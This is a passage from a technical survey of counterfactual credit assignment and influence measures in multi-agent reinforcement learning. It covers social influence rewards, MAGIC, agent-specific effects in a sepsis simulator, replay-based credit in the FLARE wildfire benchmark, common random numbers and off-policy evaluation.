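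Here a is the action K took, a′ runs over all of K's possible actions, o is J's observation, and m is the recurrent state of J's network, which serves as its memory. If there are several other agents, K's influence is the sum of its influence on each of them. During training, K's reward is a weighted sum of this influence and the environment's reward. At the fork, the same calculation gave 0.010 nats for K's usual move and 0.637 nats for its rare one.

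Both o and m have to stay fixed. For example, if both agents saw apples appear a few steps ago, both may now be heading for them. Their moves would match even if neither affected the other, and a measure that ignored J's memory could mistake this for influence.

The score also depends on the weights in step 3, which are the probabilities of K's actions given what J knows. These may differ greatly from K's own policy. Suppose K can see an apple that J cannot, and K moves towards it 99% of the time. J knows only that apples are present about half the time, so to J, K seems about equally likely to move or stay. If J follows K's lead with probability 0.8, as at the fork, K's move scores 0.193 nats with J's weights. It scores about 0.0001 nats with weights from K's own policy, because the move was almost certain.

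This basic version requires K to act first, because it compares actions within a single time step and the causal graph would contain a loop if each agent's action depended on the other's. When there are more than two agents, Jaques and colleagues divide them into influencers, which act first, and agents that the influencers can affect. The method also requires access to J's policy network, but it takes little compute, since it runs that network only once for each of K's possible actions.

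### An interventional effect in one state

Jaques and colleagues call their measure counterfactual because it is based on how J would have acted in the same situation if K had acted differently. In Pearl's terms, however, it is an interventional effect within one state. A counterfactual about J's actual move would also hold J's random draw fixed, which normally requires inferring the draw by abduction. Jaques and colleagues note that they can skip this step because they know and can store every input to J's network.

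The interventional and counterfactual probabilities can differ. Suppose J goes left at the fork with probability 0.8 if K goes left and 0.2 if K goes right. Both went left, and we want to know what J would have done if K had gone right. The interventional probability that J goes left is 0.2. To calculate the counterfactual probability, suppose J goes left whenever a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is below its probability of going left. Because J went left, the number was below 0.8. If K had gone right, J would have gone left only if the number was below 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. This answer depends on how we assume the random number determines J's action. The influence measure needs no such assumption because it compares only J's probabilities.

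### Learning a model of the other agent

An experimenter who trains both agents can run J's network on hypothetical inputs, but K usually couldn't. Jaques and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which K learns to predict the other agents' actions. Extra layers in K's network take K's observation of the environment and every agent's latest action, and predict what each agent will do next. Training these layers requires only the actions that K observes. K can then input actions it could have taken instead and compare the predictions.

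This version measures how K's action at one step affects J's action at the next, so no agent has to go first and all of them can influence one another. But prediction is harder, because the model has to predict how K's action will change the world and what J will see and remember. To limit errors, Jaques and colleagues reward K only for influencing agents within its field of view. They acknowledge that this might encourage agents to stay close together. The model also becomes outdated if J keeps learning.

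K has an advantage over an outside observer when learning such a model. K's action depends only on its observation, its memory and a random draw, so a signal that K and J share can affect K's action only through its observation and memory, which the model receives. Someone with only a log of both agents' actions could mistake the effects of the shared signal for influence, as with the two carts and the hidden light. K's model still needs overlap. If K almost always takes the same action in a given situation, the model has few examples of what follows the alternatives.

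### Cleanup and Harvest

The experiments date from 2018 and used small networks, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Five agents collected apples in each of two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. In both games, an agent can earn more in the short term by leaving the cleaning or restraint to others, but the group does better if its members cooperate.

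| Agents | Collective reward in Cleanup | Collective reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalised unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence reward with access to J's policy | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence reward for messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence reward with a learned model | 392 | 588 |

All three versions of the influence reward beat ordinary reinforcement learning in both games, but none beat the earlier method in both. The earlier method had the advantage of letting agents see one another's rewards.

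The results are for the best settings found, with five random seeds each. Jaques and colleagues excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer competitor raises the collective reward. In the version with access to J's policy, the best settings compared distributions with measures other than KL divergence. Jaques and colleagues report that the reward is robust to the choice of measure.

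In one Cleanup run, the influencer learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple and to stand still otherwise. Its actions influenced agents that couldn't see the apples because those agents could infer from its movements whether any had appeared.

In the message experiment, each agent also sent a symbol that the others received at the next step. The influence reward trained only the part of the network that chose symbols, while the part that chose actions learned from the environment's reward alone. Jaques and colleagues argue that an agent would therefore learn to respond to a message only if doing so helped it earn reward.

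An agent's influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of time steps. The symbols agents sent were clearly related to listeners' next actions only at steps where influence was at least average. Averaging influence over the whole episode would therefore have revealed little about how strongly messages mattered at those steps.

The more messages influenced an agent, the more reward it tended to earn. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. We would expect this if the messages were useful, but settings that help agents learn in general could also increase both influence and reward. A better test would be to scramble the messages between trained agents and measure how much reward they lose.

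### Influence on the other agent's next state

K can also affect J without changing J's action. If K blocks a doorway, J may press forward exactly as before but get nowhere. The measure of Du and colleagues, called SCIC, therefore looks at J's next state. It is the mutual information between that state and K's action, given K's current state s:

influence = I(J's next state; K's action | K's state = s)

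A network first learns to predict J's next state from K's state and action. Du and colleagues then feed it actions drawn with equal probability and average 64 predictions to approximate J's next state when K's action is unknown. A second network, T, estimates the mutual information using an inequality that holds for any function T:

I(X; Y) ≥ E[T(X, Y)] − ln E′[exp T(X, Y)]

E averages over values of X and Y that occur together, and E′ averages over values drawn independently. Training adjusts T to maximize the right-hand side, so a poorly trained T tends to understate the influence.

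SCIC requires all the agents' states during training but not afterwards. It adds the two kinds of network to the training and requires an estimate for each ordered pair of agents, or 20 estimates for five agents. It measures influence only one step ahead and conditions on K's state but not J's. If K's state doesn't include J's position, and K can affect J only when they are close together, SCIC averages over cases where K has influence and cases where it has none.

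Drawing K's actions at random when querying the model doesn't remove bias that the model learned from its data. If we trained a model on the log of the two carts but left out the light, it would reproduce the misleading pattern in that log, and we would measure influence where there is none. To correct this, we would have to include the light in the model's inputs or randomise the first cart's actions in the environment.

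Du and colleagues tested the random draws on a task where five predators chase a prey, and found that performance was worse when K's actions were drawn from stored experience instead. They attribute this to the stored actions, which came from a mixture of old policies, and conclude that intervention makes the estimates more accurate. But the test measured how well the predators learned, so it is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

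### Looking several steps ahead

An action can have no immediate effect on a teammate but a large one later. For example, K might step out of J's way so that J can cut off the prey several moves later. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, measure such delayed effects with a learned model that predicts the next state of the whole environment:

1. Start from a recorded state and predict what follows K's real action.
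2. Replace K's action with an alternative, keep the other agents' actions for that step the same, and predict again. Repeat for 64 alternatives.
3. From the second step on, let every agent's current policy respond to the predicted states.
4. At each step, measure how far each teammate's features, such as position and health, differ between the real action and the alternatives.

influence = Σ wₕ × average of ‖zⱼ(real action, h) − zⱼ(alternative, h)‖

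Here h is the number of steps ahead, wₕ is the weight for that step, and zⱼ contains teammate j's standardised features. The average is over teammates and alternatives.

With five agents and three steps, the alternatives alone require 5 × 64 × 3 = 960 model predictions for each recorded moment. Yu and colleagues report that training took only about 10% more computation than with SCIC. As with SCIC, agents don't need the model after training.

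Random draws can inflate the score. If policies choose later actions at random and each prediction uses different draws, the predicted futures will differ even when K's action has no effect. Using the same draws for the real action and the alternatives avoids this. The paper's error analysis assumes either shared draws or a deterministic environment.

Errors in the learned model also accumulate with each step. Yu and colleagues tested different horizons on three maps from a StarCraft combat benchmark and measured separability, which is how well the predicted differences distinguish actions with large true effects from actions with small ones. A separability of 0.5 is no better than chance.

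| Steps ahead | Separability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 82.5% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 86.1% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 88.8% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 86.3% |
| 8 | 0.58 | 74.7% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 68.2% |

Looking three steps ahead gave the best win rate. Looking eight or more steps ahead did worse than the same learning algorithm without any influence reward, which won 75.6% of the time. Separability is more useful than win rate for judging the measure because it compares the estimated effects with the true ones, but the true effects are difficult to know outside a simulator.

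Across six StarCraft maps, MAGIC won 86.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for SCIC. These are the developers' own results, from five random seeds.

### When influence is not cooperation

A measure of how much K changes J's behaviour doesn't distinguish helping from hindering. Jaques and colleagues tested their influence reward in a simple game where K could free J from a box or collect apples. K opened the box in 88% of episodes with the reward and in none without it. But if J had started outside the box and K could lock it in, the same reward might well have encouraged K to do so. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may be able to influence others in uncooperative ways.

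MAGIC addresses this by multiplying the influence score by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. The gate depends on an estimate of the team's advantage at that step:

team advantage = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the team's reward from the environment, V is the value of a state, and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The gate is close to 1 when the step went much better than expected and close to 0 when it went much worse. Removing the gate reduced the average win rate on the three maps from 88.8% to 84.4%.

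The gate is the same for every agent, so it doesn't show whose influence helped. If J catches the prey even though K got in its way, the gate opens for both, and K is rewarded for obstructing J. Yu and colleagues describe the gate as a filter that isn't meant to assign credit to individual agents.

We can also measure influence directly in terms of J's return. Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2022), in *Detecting influence structures in multi-agent reinforcement learning systems*, define K's influence on J by the largest impact that K can have on J's expected return. Their state impact measure applies to a single state, and their total impact measure gives an overall figure. For one state, the idea can be written as:

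impact = max over a of Qⱼ(s, a) − min over a of Qⱼ(s, a)

Qⱼ(s, a) is J's expected return when K takes action a in state s. At the fork, if J earns 1 for going left and 0 for going right, the impact equals the average effect, 0.6. This measure would detect K taking an apple that J was about to reach, even if J's next action stayed the same. It would not detect a change in J's behaviour that did not affect J's return.

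To calculate the impact, we need an estimate of J's expected return for each of K's actions, learned from J's rewards. Errors in these estimates tend to make the impact too large, because taking the maximum tends to select overestimates and taking the minimum tends to select underestimates. The maximum or minimum may also come from an action that K never takes. Because impact is a range, it has no sign, so we have to look at the Q-values to see whether K's actual choice helped J.

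### Effects that pass through chosen agents

Sometimes we want to know how much of an action's effect on the outcome comes through other agents' responses. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) consider an AI system that recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician who can override them. A different recommendation might have saved a patient because it was a better treatment, or because it would have prompted the clinician to override it. The AI's original recommendation was itself the problem only in the first case.

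Their measure compares three runs with the same random draws:

1. Change the AI's recommendation and record what everyone does afterwards.
2. Keep the original recommendation and record what everyone does afterwards.
3. Keep the original recommendation, but make the clinician repeat the actions from run 1 and the AI repeat its later actions from run 2.

agent-specific effect = P(patient survives in run 3) − P(patient survives in run 2)

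More generally, we can choose any group of agents to take their actions from run 1. If we choose only J, and J acts only once, the result is the natural indirect effect through J, which was 0.6 at the fork and 0 at the heavy door.

When agents act repeatedly, simpler definitions can mismeasure influence. Suppose a clinician ignores the AI's recommendations but takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. A different recommendation could make the patient critical, causing the clinician to take over. If we block the recommendation's direct effect on the patient, the patient's condition doesn't change, so the clinician never takes over and the measured effect is zero. If we leave the direct effect in place, we can attribute influence to a clinician who never overrides anything. The third run avoids both problems by using the clinician's responses to the full change while giving the patient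 the original recommendation.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the measure in a sepsis simulator, where a trained policy acted as the clinician and a trust setting determined how often the clinician overrode the AI. In treatments that had failed, they found 9,197 alternative actions by the AI or the clinician that would each, on its own, probably have led to success, with an estimated effect of at least 0.8.

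For the AI's actions, the effect through the clinician fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician never intervened, although a simpler path-based measure remained positive. With trust at 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's alternative actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. Much of the apparent benefit of a better recommendation therefore came from the clinician's response. These figures don't apply to AI recommendations in general, because the researchers selected only actions with large total effects and the clinician was simulated.

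Calculating the effect for a past episode requires the full record, every agent's policy, and the environment's transition probabilities. Triantafyllou and colleagues infer the random draws from the record, carry out the changed runs, and average over 100 samples. Even experimental data don't generally determine the effect without an assumption about how noise affects each variable. In a separate test with six agents and a known causal model, the wrong assumption could cause large errors. The pattern in the sepsis results held under five other versions of the assumption, which supports the pattern but not the individual numbers. The method also assumes no hidden confounders.

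### Dividing the effect between agents and environment

In a follow-up paper, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide an action's total effect into two parts. Write Y(x, R(x′)) for the expected outcome when the environment receives action x but all the agents later act as they would have after action x′. For an original action a* and an alternative a:

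- Effect through agents: Y(a*, R(a)) − Y(a*, R(a*))
- Effect through the environment: Y(a, R(a)) − Y(a*, R(a))

The two parts always add up to the total effect, Y(a, R(a)) − Y(a*, R(a*)). In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation at step 10 and the treatment later failed. Giving the patient vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation would have led to success with an estimated probability of 0.82. Of this, 0.374 came through the agents' later actions and 0.446 through the patient's condition.

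As at the heavy door, the split depends on which change we make first, here the agents' responses.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the first part among individual agents, because the effects measured through each agent separately don't generally add up to the effect through all the agents together. In the sepsis simulator, the discrepancy was as high as 95%. Calculating Shapley values exactly is practical only for small teams.

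The method divides the second part among the patient's states according to how much the chance events at each state contribute to the uncertainty in that part of the effect. In the example, the state at step 13, three steps after the changed treatment, gets nearly all of it. If neither the environment nor the policies involve chance, there is no uncertainty to divide, so the method can't assign shares.

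Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the results to assign blame. We might expect a clinician to foresee how a treatment will affect the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI system will respond. In their example, the clinician would then bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10, and the rest of the effect would be attributed to the AI's later responses. That figure depends on the choice of order, so it would be risky to treat it as a precise measure of responsibility.

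The Shapley shares can also miss agents that act only by giving instructions. In another experiment, a language model told two simulated robots which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers made the second robot pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the language model responded by sending it to the green delivery point. The second robot still received all of the agents' share and the language model received none, because changing the instruction had no effect while the robot repeated its original movements, and the robot's new movements had their full effect whatever the instruction was. To find out how much the new instruction mattered, we would have to keep the original instruction after the robot picks up the green object and let the robot respond to that instruction.

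## Replaying an episode with a different action

If we can save and restore a simulator's state, we can return to any decision in an episode, change the action and see what follows. This requires no learned model of the environment or the other agents. Where no such simulator exists, as with most physical robots, researchers have to infer the outcome of the action not taken from logs. Agents built on language models can be easier to restore, because the text so far may determine the whole state.

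### From a saved moment to an effect

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pause at the decision and save everything that affects what happens next: the state of the environment, every agent's memory, and the state of the random number generator.
2. Run the episode to the end with the original action and record the return.
3. Restore the saved moment and change one agent's action, keeping the other agents' actions for that step.
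4. Run to the end again with the same policies, letting every agent respond to what it now observes.
5. Subtract one return from the other.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) presents FLARE, a firefighting simulator built for experiments of this kind. Each save includes the agents' positions, water and refill timers as well as the fire, because a ground crew's move can block an aircraft's water drop.

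If we restore the random number generator before replaying the episode with a different action, we get the counterfactual for that one episode, with the same random draws as before. To get the effect of the action in that environment state, we repeat the comparison with fresh draws and average the results.

Suppose K went right at the fork, J saw this and also went right, and the heavy door stayed shut because it opens only if both agents go left and push. We replay the episode but send K left. With fresh draws, J follows and the door opens in 80% of replays. With J's original draw, a single replay shows whether J would have followed in that episode. J went right after K did, so its draw was above 0.2, and J follows K left if that draw is also below 0.8. Over many such episodes, the door therefore opens in 0.6 / 0.8 = 75% of them.

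We keep the other agents' recorded actions only for the step we change. All agents in FLARE act at once, so none could respond to the new action before the next step. From then on, we let them react. If we also replayed J's later recorded move, J would go right as before and the door would stay shut every time, because we would have blocked the part of the effect that passes through J.

### Difference rewards

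One use of replay is to train teams whose members all receive the same reward. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, describe the difficulty of training such teams as a signal-to-noise problem. If a hundred agents each add an independent and equally variable amount to the team's reward, 99% of the variance each agent sees comes from the other ninety-nine, so it can hardly tell whether its own action helped.

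Their solution, now usually called a *difference reward*, compares the team's reward with what the team would have received if the agent had taken a default action c, such as doing nothing:

difference reward = r(s, a) − r(s, a with agent i's action replaced by c)

Here s is the state and a is the list of all the agents' actions. With the hundred agents, the subtraction removes the other agents' contributions completely. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so any action that raises the difference reward also raises the team's reward for that step.

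The default action can be hard to choose. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes an alternative, the *aristocrat utility*, which compares the agent's action with its average action. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version that weights the possible actions by the agent's own policy, much as the advantage does.

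Difference rewards don't divide the team's reward into shares. If both agents push the heavy door and the team earns 1, removing either push would keep the door shut, so each agent gets 1. If either push were enough to open the door, each agent would get 0. K also gets 0 if it pushes the heavy door alone and the door stays shut, so the reward doesn't encourage K to keep trying until J joins in. Moghaddasi mentions D++, a method that addresses this last case by adding imaginary copies of the agent and measuring how the team's score changes.

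The formula covers a single step, so computing it takes only one extra simulated step for each agent. But it misses delayed effects. Suppose a crew clears a strip of ground that stops the fire ten steps later. Removing the crew's action at the step when the fire arrives leaves the strip in place, so the crew gets no credit for it.

Adding up one-step difference rewards over the episode doesn't solve this. Castellini and colleagues offer a proof that training on such sums leaves the expected policy update unchanged. However, the proof assumes that the agent's earlier actions cannot affect the terms subtracted at later steps, and the cleared strip is a counterexample.

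Replaying to the end of the episode captures the strip's later benefit and the teammates' responses, but it takes far more computation. For one agent with 20 possible actions, replaying each action 16 times requires 320 continuations from a single moment. The results are also noisier, because more random events can affect the outcome.

### Common random numbers

We can reduce the noise by using the same random draws in the runs we compare, a technique called *common random numbers*. Let σ be the standard deviation of the return, assumed equal for both actions, and let ρ be the correlation between the two returns in a pair of runs. Then:

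variance of the difference = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

The average difference over n pairs has a standard error of √(2σ²(1 − ρ) / n), where σ is the standard deviation of the return and ρ is the correlation between the two returns in a pair. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each happens about half the time, σ is about 0.5. With independent runs, ρ is 0, and a standard error of 0.01 requires 2 × 0.25 / 0.0001 = 5,000 pairs. If shared random draws raise ρ to 0.9, 500 pairs are enough.

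The saving is smaller when the action changes many of the outcomes. J's draw produces the same move after either of K's actions only if it is below 0.2 or above 0.8. This happens 40% of the time and makes ρ 0.25. Measuring the effect of 0.6 at the fork to the same precision would take 2,400 pairs with shared draws and 3,200 without. Common random numbers are most needed, and help most, when the effect is small compared with the luck that both runs share.

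In an extreme case from FLARE, Moghaddasi replayed single steps from 32 saved moments, with and without one agent's firefighting. The variance of the difference was 934 times larger when the two versions had independent fire draws than when they shared them, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.999 with shared draws. Firefighting cannot increase burning in FLARE, but 46.9% of the estimates showed an increase with independent draws, compared with none with shared draws. The test used an earlier version of FLARE's rules, and its single-step runs had no time to diverge.

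### When the draws stop matching

Two runs that start from the same seed can still draw different random numbers for the same event. An ordinary random number generator produces a fixed sequence, and each request takes the next number. If one run makes an extra request, all its later events get different numbers from those in the other run.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives an example from a disease simulation. The program uses the first random number to decide whether person 1 becomes infected. If so, it uses the second to draw an incubation time and the third to decide whether person 2 becomes infected. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program doesn't draw an incubation time, so it uses the second number for person 2. Vaccinating person 1 can therefore change whether person 2 becomes infected, even though the disease model contains no link between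 them.

The same thing can happen in a game if changing an action adds an extra enemy whose movements use up random numbers. Averages over many seeds remain correct, because each run on its own is a valid sample. But we lose much of the precision gained from sharing draws, and a single pair of runs no longer shows what would have happened in that episode.

Giving each kind of event its own random number generator prevents extra draws for one kind from shifting the draws for another, though draws can still shift among events of the same kind. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate generator for every type of decision, sets it to a known position at each time step, and assigns each simulated person a fixed place in the generator's output. For some applications, this cut the number of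 simulations needed for a given standard error more than tenfold.

Buffalo and colleagues instead calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "agent J, step 40, choice of action". Extra events then don't change the numbers that other events receive. To check for misalignment, we can add a change that draws random numbers but has no other effect in the model, like a vaccine with zero efficacy. If the outcomes change, the draws are misaligned, but unchanged outcomes don't rule out a misalignment that the test didn't trigger.

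We still have to decide which events in the two runs count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues describe a patient who has an appointment with one health worker in the first run and with a different worker in the second. We could attach the random draw for infection to the appointment, so that both runs share it, or to the pair of people, so that they don't. Similarly, after we change a policy's action, J may be at a door at step 40 in one run and in a corridor in the other, and we have to decide whether its two choices should share a draw. Some events in one run have no counterpart in the other.

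The runs eventually diverge even when their random draws match perfectly. If the changed action sends a fire into another part of the map, the same random numbers apply to different burning cells, and ρ falls.

### Replacing replay with a learned critic

Many simulators can't restore an arbitrary moment, and replaying every agent's alternatives during training is expensive. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced a method called COMA that avoids the extra simulations. It trains a critic, Q(s, a), to predict the team's return from the state and all the agents' actions. Agent i's credit is then:

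credit = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b) Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by b)

The sum runs over the agent's possible actions b, and πᵢ(b) is the probability that its policy takes b. This is an advantage for one agent, with its teammates' current actions held fixed. Suppose K and J now choose at the same moment, J goes left, and the return is 1 if the heavy door opens. A correct critic predicts 1 if K goes left and 0 if K goes right. Since K goes left with probability 0.9, its credit for going left is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

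Eight agents with 20 actions each have 20⁸, or 25.6 billion, combinations of actions, far too many for a network to have one output for each. COMA's critic instead takes the actions of one agent's teammates as inputs and outputs a value for each action that agent could take. A single pass through the network gives all the values needed to compute that agent's credit.

Foerster and colleagues found that COMA outperformed the other critic-based multi-agent methods they tested in StarCraft battles. But Castellini and colleagues argue that such a critic is hard to train, because its training targets include its own predictions, which keep changing. They suggest learning to predict the reward for one step instead. This is an ordinary prediction problem, but it brings back the problem of delayed effects. In *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range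 Interactions*, Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) calculate a similar credit from a critic that predicts the value of states, which they consider more stable than one that predicts the value of actions.

A critic of this kind can also fit its training data perfectly and still give the wrong credit. Each example contains the return after the action the agent took, but not the returns after the alternatives. Suppose K happened to go left every time it reached the door in the training data. A critic that predicts 1 for left and 0 for right fits the data as well as one that predicts 1 for left and 5 for right. The first gives K a credit of 0.1 for going left, and the second gives 1 − (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5) = −0.4.

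Moghaddasi proves in general that if we add λ to the predicted value of an action that never appears in the data for that situation, the fit stays the same but the credit for the action taken changes by −pλ, where p is the policy's probability of taking the missing action. The proof assumes that the critic can assign any value to an unseen combination. Real networks are more constrained because they use the same weights for every input, but their predictions for untaken actions are still not guaranteed to be right. The underlying problem is a lack of overlap, since fitting the returns would determine the credit if there were enough data on every action in every situation.

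### Replayed and learned credit in FLARE

Moghaddasi compared the two kinds of credit in FLARE, where four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a randomly spreading fire on a 64 × 64 grid for up to 100 steps. At each step, every agent chooses one of 20 combinations of a movement and a way of fighting the fire. The burn score is the time each cell spends burning, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better.

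All the teams learned with MAPPO, a standard algorithm for training groups of agents, but they received different feedback:

| Feedback | What each agent receives | Burn score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | A penalty for the burning added across the whole map | 26.6% |
| Local reward | A reward for each cell it treats in or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Replayed credit | The burning that its own firefighting prevented in that step | 20.9% |
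| Learned credit | The credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

To calculate replayed credit, the simulator repeats a step with the same random fire draw but without one agent's firefighting. The agent's movement stays the same, so movement receives no credit in that step. It can still receive credit through the learning algorithm, which also counts later rewards, such as those for fighting the fire after reaching it. If two agents treat the same cell in the same way, neither receives credit for it, because removing either agent's treatment alone changes nothing.

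Each score is the average of the middle four of eight training runs, all tested on the same 30 new fires. Replayed credit beat both the shared and the local reward in all eight pairs of runs with matching seeds. It led the shared reward by 5.76 percentage points (95% interval 3.65 to 7.73). Its lead over the local reward shows the benefit didn't come simply from giving each agent its own feedback or rewarding work near the fire.

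The advantage also held under two rule changes that limited the ground crews' water and let them start firebreaks from burned ground. With both changes, the burn score was 11.3% with replayed credit, 17.5% with the local reward and 21.2% with the shared reward.

Learned credit did worse than replayed credit in all eight pairs and no better than the shared reward. In four of the eight runs, the policy had stopped learning because all its outputs were beyond the limits the training code imposed. Removing the limits didn't help. The burn score was 27.3%, compared with 26.6% for the shared reward in new runs with the same seeds. Additionally training the critic on one-step replays of untaken actions gave 26.9%. The comparisons with learned credit are less controlled than the one between shared reward and replayed credit, because switching to learned credit also changes the critic and how the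 algorithm calculates advantages.

### Checking the critics against replay

Moghaddasi then examined the critics from the four learned-credit runs in which the policy could still learn. For each critic, the check covered eight agents at each of eight saved moments, or 64 cases. In each case, Moghaddasi replayed the episode to its end 16 times for each of the agent's 20 actions, using the same random draws for every action.

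The four critics did well on the usual test, accounting for over 90% of the variation in the returns after the actions taken (R² of 0.91 to 0.95), but the credit they assigned was 9 to 16 times as large as the credit measured by replay. With 64 replays per action at moments earlier in the episode, it was 20 to 42 times as large. The ratio rises with more replays because they reduce the noise that inflates the replayed credit. Giving every action zero credit would have been more accurate than using any of the critics.

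A critic can predict returns well and still misjudge credit because one action usually affects the return far less than everything else does. In the check with 16 replays, the critics' typical error in predicting the return was roughly 80 to 160 times the typical size of the replayed credit. A critic with errors that large can still have a high R², but the errors can easily hide the differences between actions.

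In 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 cases, none of the 20 actions changed the return in any replay, but the critic still assigned them credit. Each critic also ranked the actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, with median rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. Rankings from untrained critics of the same design were just as similar across agents, so training had not made the rankings specific to each agent.

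The exaggerated size doesn't by itself explain why learned credit trained worse policies. MAPPO rescales the credit within each batch, so multiplying all of it by ten would make no difference. The ranking of the actions matters more for learning, and replay could not determine it. Moghaddasi ran 256 replays per action for one critic, and even that didn't reach the precision set in advance for judging the ranking. The nearly identical rankings are suspicious, but they don't prove that the critics ranked the actions wrongly.

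The study is a single-author preprint that covers one environment, one learning algorithm and one family of critics, so the error ratios may be very different in other settings. Seven of the eight moments in the original check came late in the episode, when fewer actions could still change the outcome. The training result has some support from Castellini and colleagues, whose difference-reward methods also outperformed COMA, particularly with more agents.

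### Finding the decisions that matter

Replay can also show which of a single policy's decisions matter. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, score a decision by comparing the policy's chosen action with a random one at that step, while the policy makes all the other decisions as usual:

effect = expected return with the chosen action − average expected return with a random action

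A move's advantage is zero wherever the policy always makes that move. Using a random action as the reference avoids this problem. At the fork, K's usual move to the left scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 with this reference, but its advantage is 0.06.

McNamee and Chockler test the ranking by keeping the policy's own actions in the highest-ranked states and choosing randomly everywhere else. With a good ranking, the agent should recover most of the original reward while following the policy in only a few states. They tried this in 20 small grid worlds where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. The ranking did about as well as an earlier method, which randomises decisions in many runs and looks for states where randomising tends to accompany failure. The causal score is easier to interpret, but these preliminary results don't show that it is better at finding important decisions.

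An easy decision can get a high score. States beside lava may rank highly because one random step there can end the episode, even if the right move is obvious. Changing one decision at a time can also miss decisions that can make up for each other. If the agent needs a key and passes one in each of two rooms, a random action in either room may not affect the outcome, but random actions in both could leave it without a key. McNamee and Chockler leave such combinations to future work.

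## Estimating counterfactuals when an episode cannot be replayed

A hospital can't return a patient to the hour before a treatment, and a warehouse can't put its forklifts back exactly as they were. When an episode can't be replayed, researchers have only logs of what a policy observed, what it did and what followed. Logs can often show how well a different policy would do on average. They are much less reliable for estimating how one particular episode would have gone under that policy, and even unlimited logs can be insufficient to determine this.

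### Average effects from logs

Suppose we have a log of 1,000 rounds at the fork. K goes left with probability 0.9, and J then goes left with probability 0.8 if K went left and 0.2 if K went right. We can estimate how often J would go left if K always went right by looking at the rounds where K did go right. There are about 100 of these, and J went left in about 20 of them, so the estimate is about 0.2.

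*Importance weighting* extends this to any policy. We multiply each episode's return by a weight that shows how much more likely the new policy is than the logged one to choose the same actions, then average over the log:

weight = product over all steps of π_new(action | state) / π_log(action | state)

If K always goes right, the weight is 1 / 0.1 = 10 for rounds where it went right and 0 for the others, and the weighted average is 0.1 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.2. This estimate has a standard error of 0.044, compared with 0.016 for always going left, because only a tenth of the logged rounds contribute to it.

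The method requires no hidden confounders, meaning that among cases with the same logged state, the choice of action must be unrelated to how each action would have turned out. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls this ignorability. If the logged policy is a program, we can often guarantee it by recording the program's inputs and action probabilities, since the only other influence on its action is its own random draw. We can't guarantee it for a doctor, who may act on something that isn't in the record.

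The method also requires overlap. If K had never gone right, no weighting could show what J does when K goes right.

### How overlap fails

A log can have excellent overlap at every step and still be useless for evaluating a long plan. Suppose the logged policy always picks between two actions at random. A fixed 20-step plan then matches, on average, one episode in 2²⁰ (1,048,576). Each matching episode gets a weight of 2²⁰, and the rest get 0. Even a log of a million episodes has a 39% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimate is zero however good the plan is.

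Policies that resemble the logged one are easier to evaluate. If the new policy chooses one of the two actions with probability 0.6 at every step, 1,000 logged episodes provide about as much information as 460 episodes of the new policy, by the usual approximation. If the probability is 0.9, about 20,000 logged episodes provide as much information as one episode of the new policy.

Researchers often record more variables about each situation to make hidden confounding less plausible, but D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that this also makes overlap harder to satisfy. The more we know about a situation, the better we can usually predict which action was taken.

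For example, suppose a remote operator makes the warehouse cart go half the time and wait the other half, and we record 100 independent yes-or-no features of the scene. Each feature is present in 60% of the cases where the cart goes and 40% of those where it waits. Knowing one feature shifts the probability of going from 0.5 to only 0.6 or 0.4. But in a typical case, about 60 features favor the action taken and 40 favor the other, so the combined odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, for the action taken, and we would almost never find the other action in a comparable situation.

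Many analyses need *strict overlap*, which means that the probability of each action stays above some fixed minimum. D'Amour and colleagues prove that strict overlap limits the average difference in the variables' means between the two groups, and that this limit shrinks as the number of variables grows. The example's difference of 0.2 in every feature therefore can't persist under strict overlap if we keep adding independent features.

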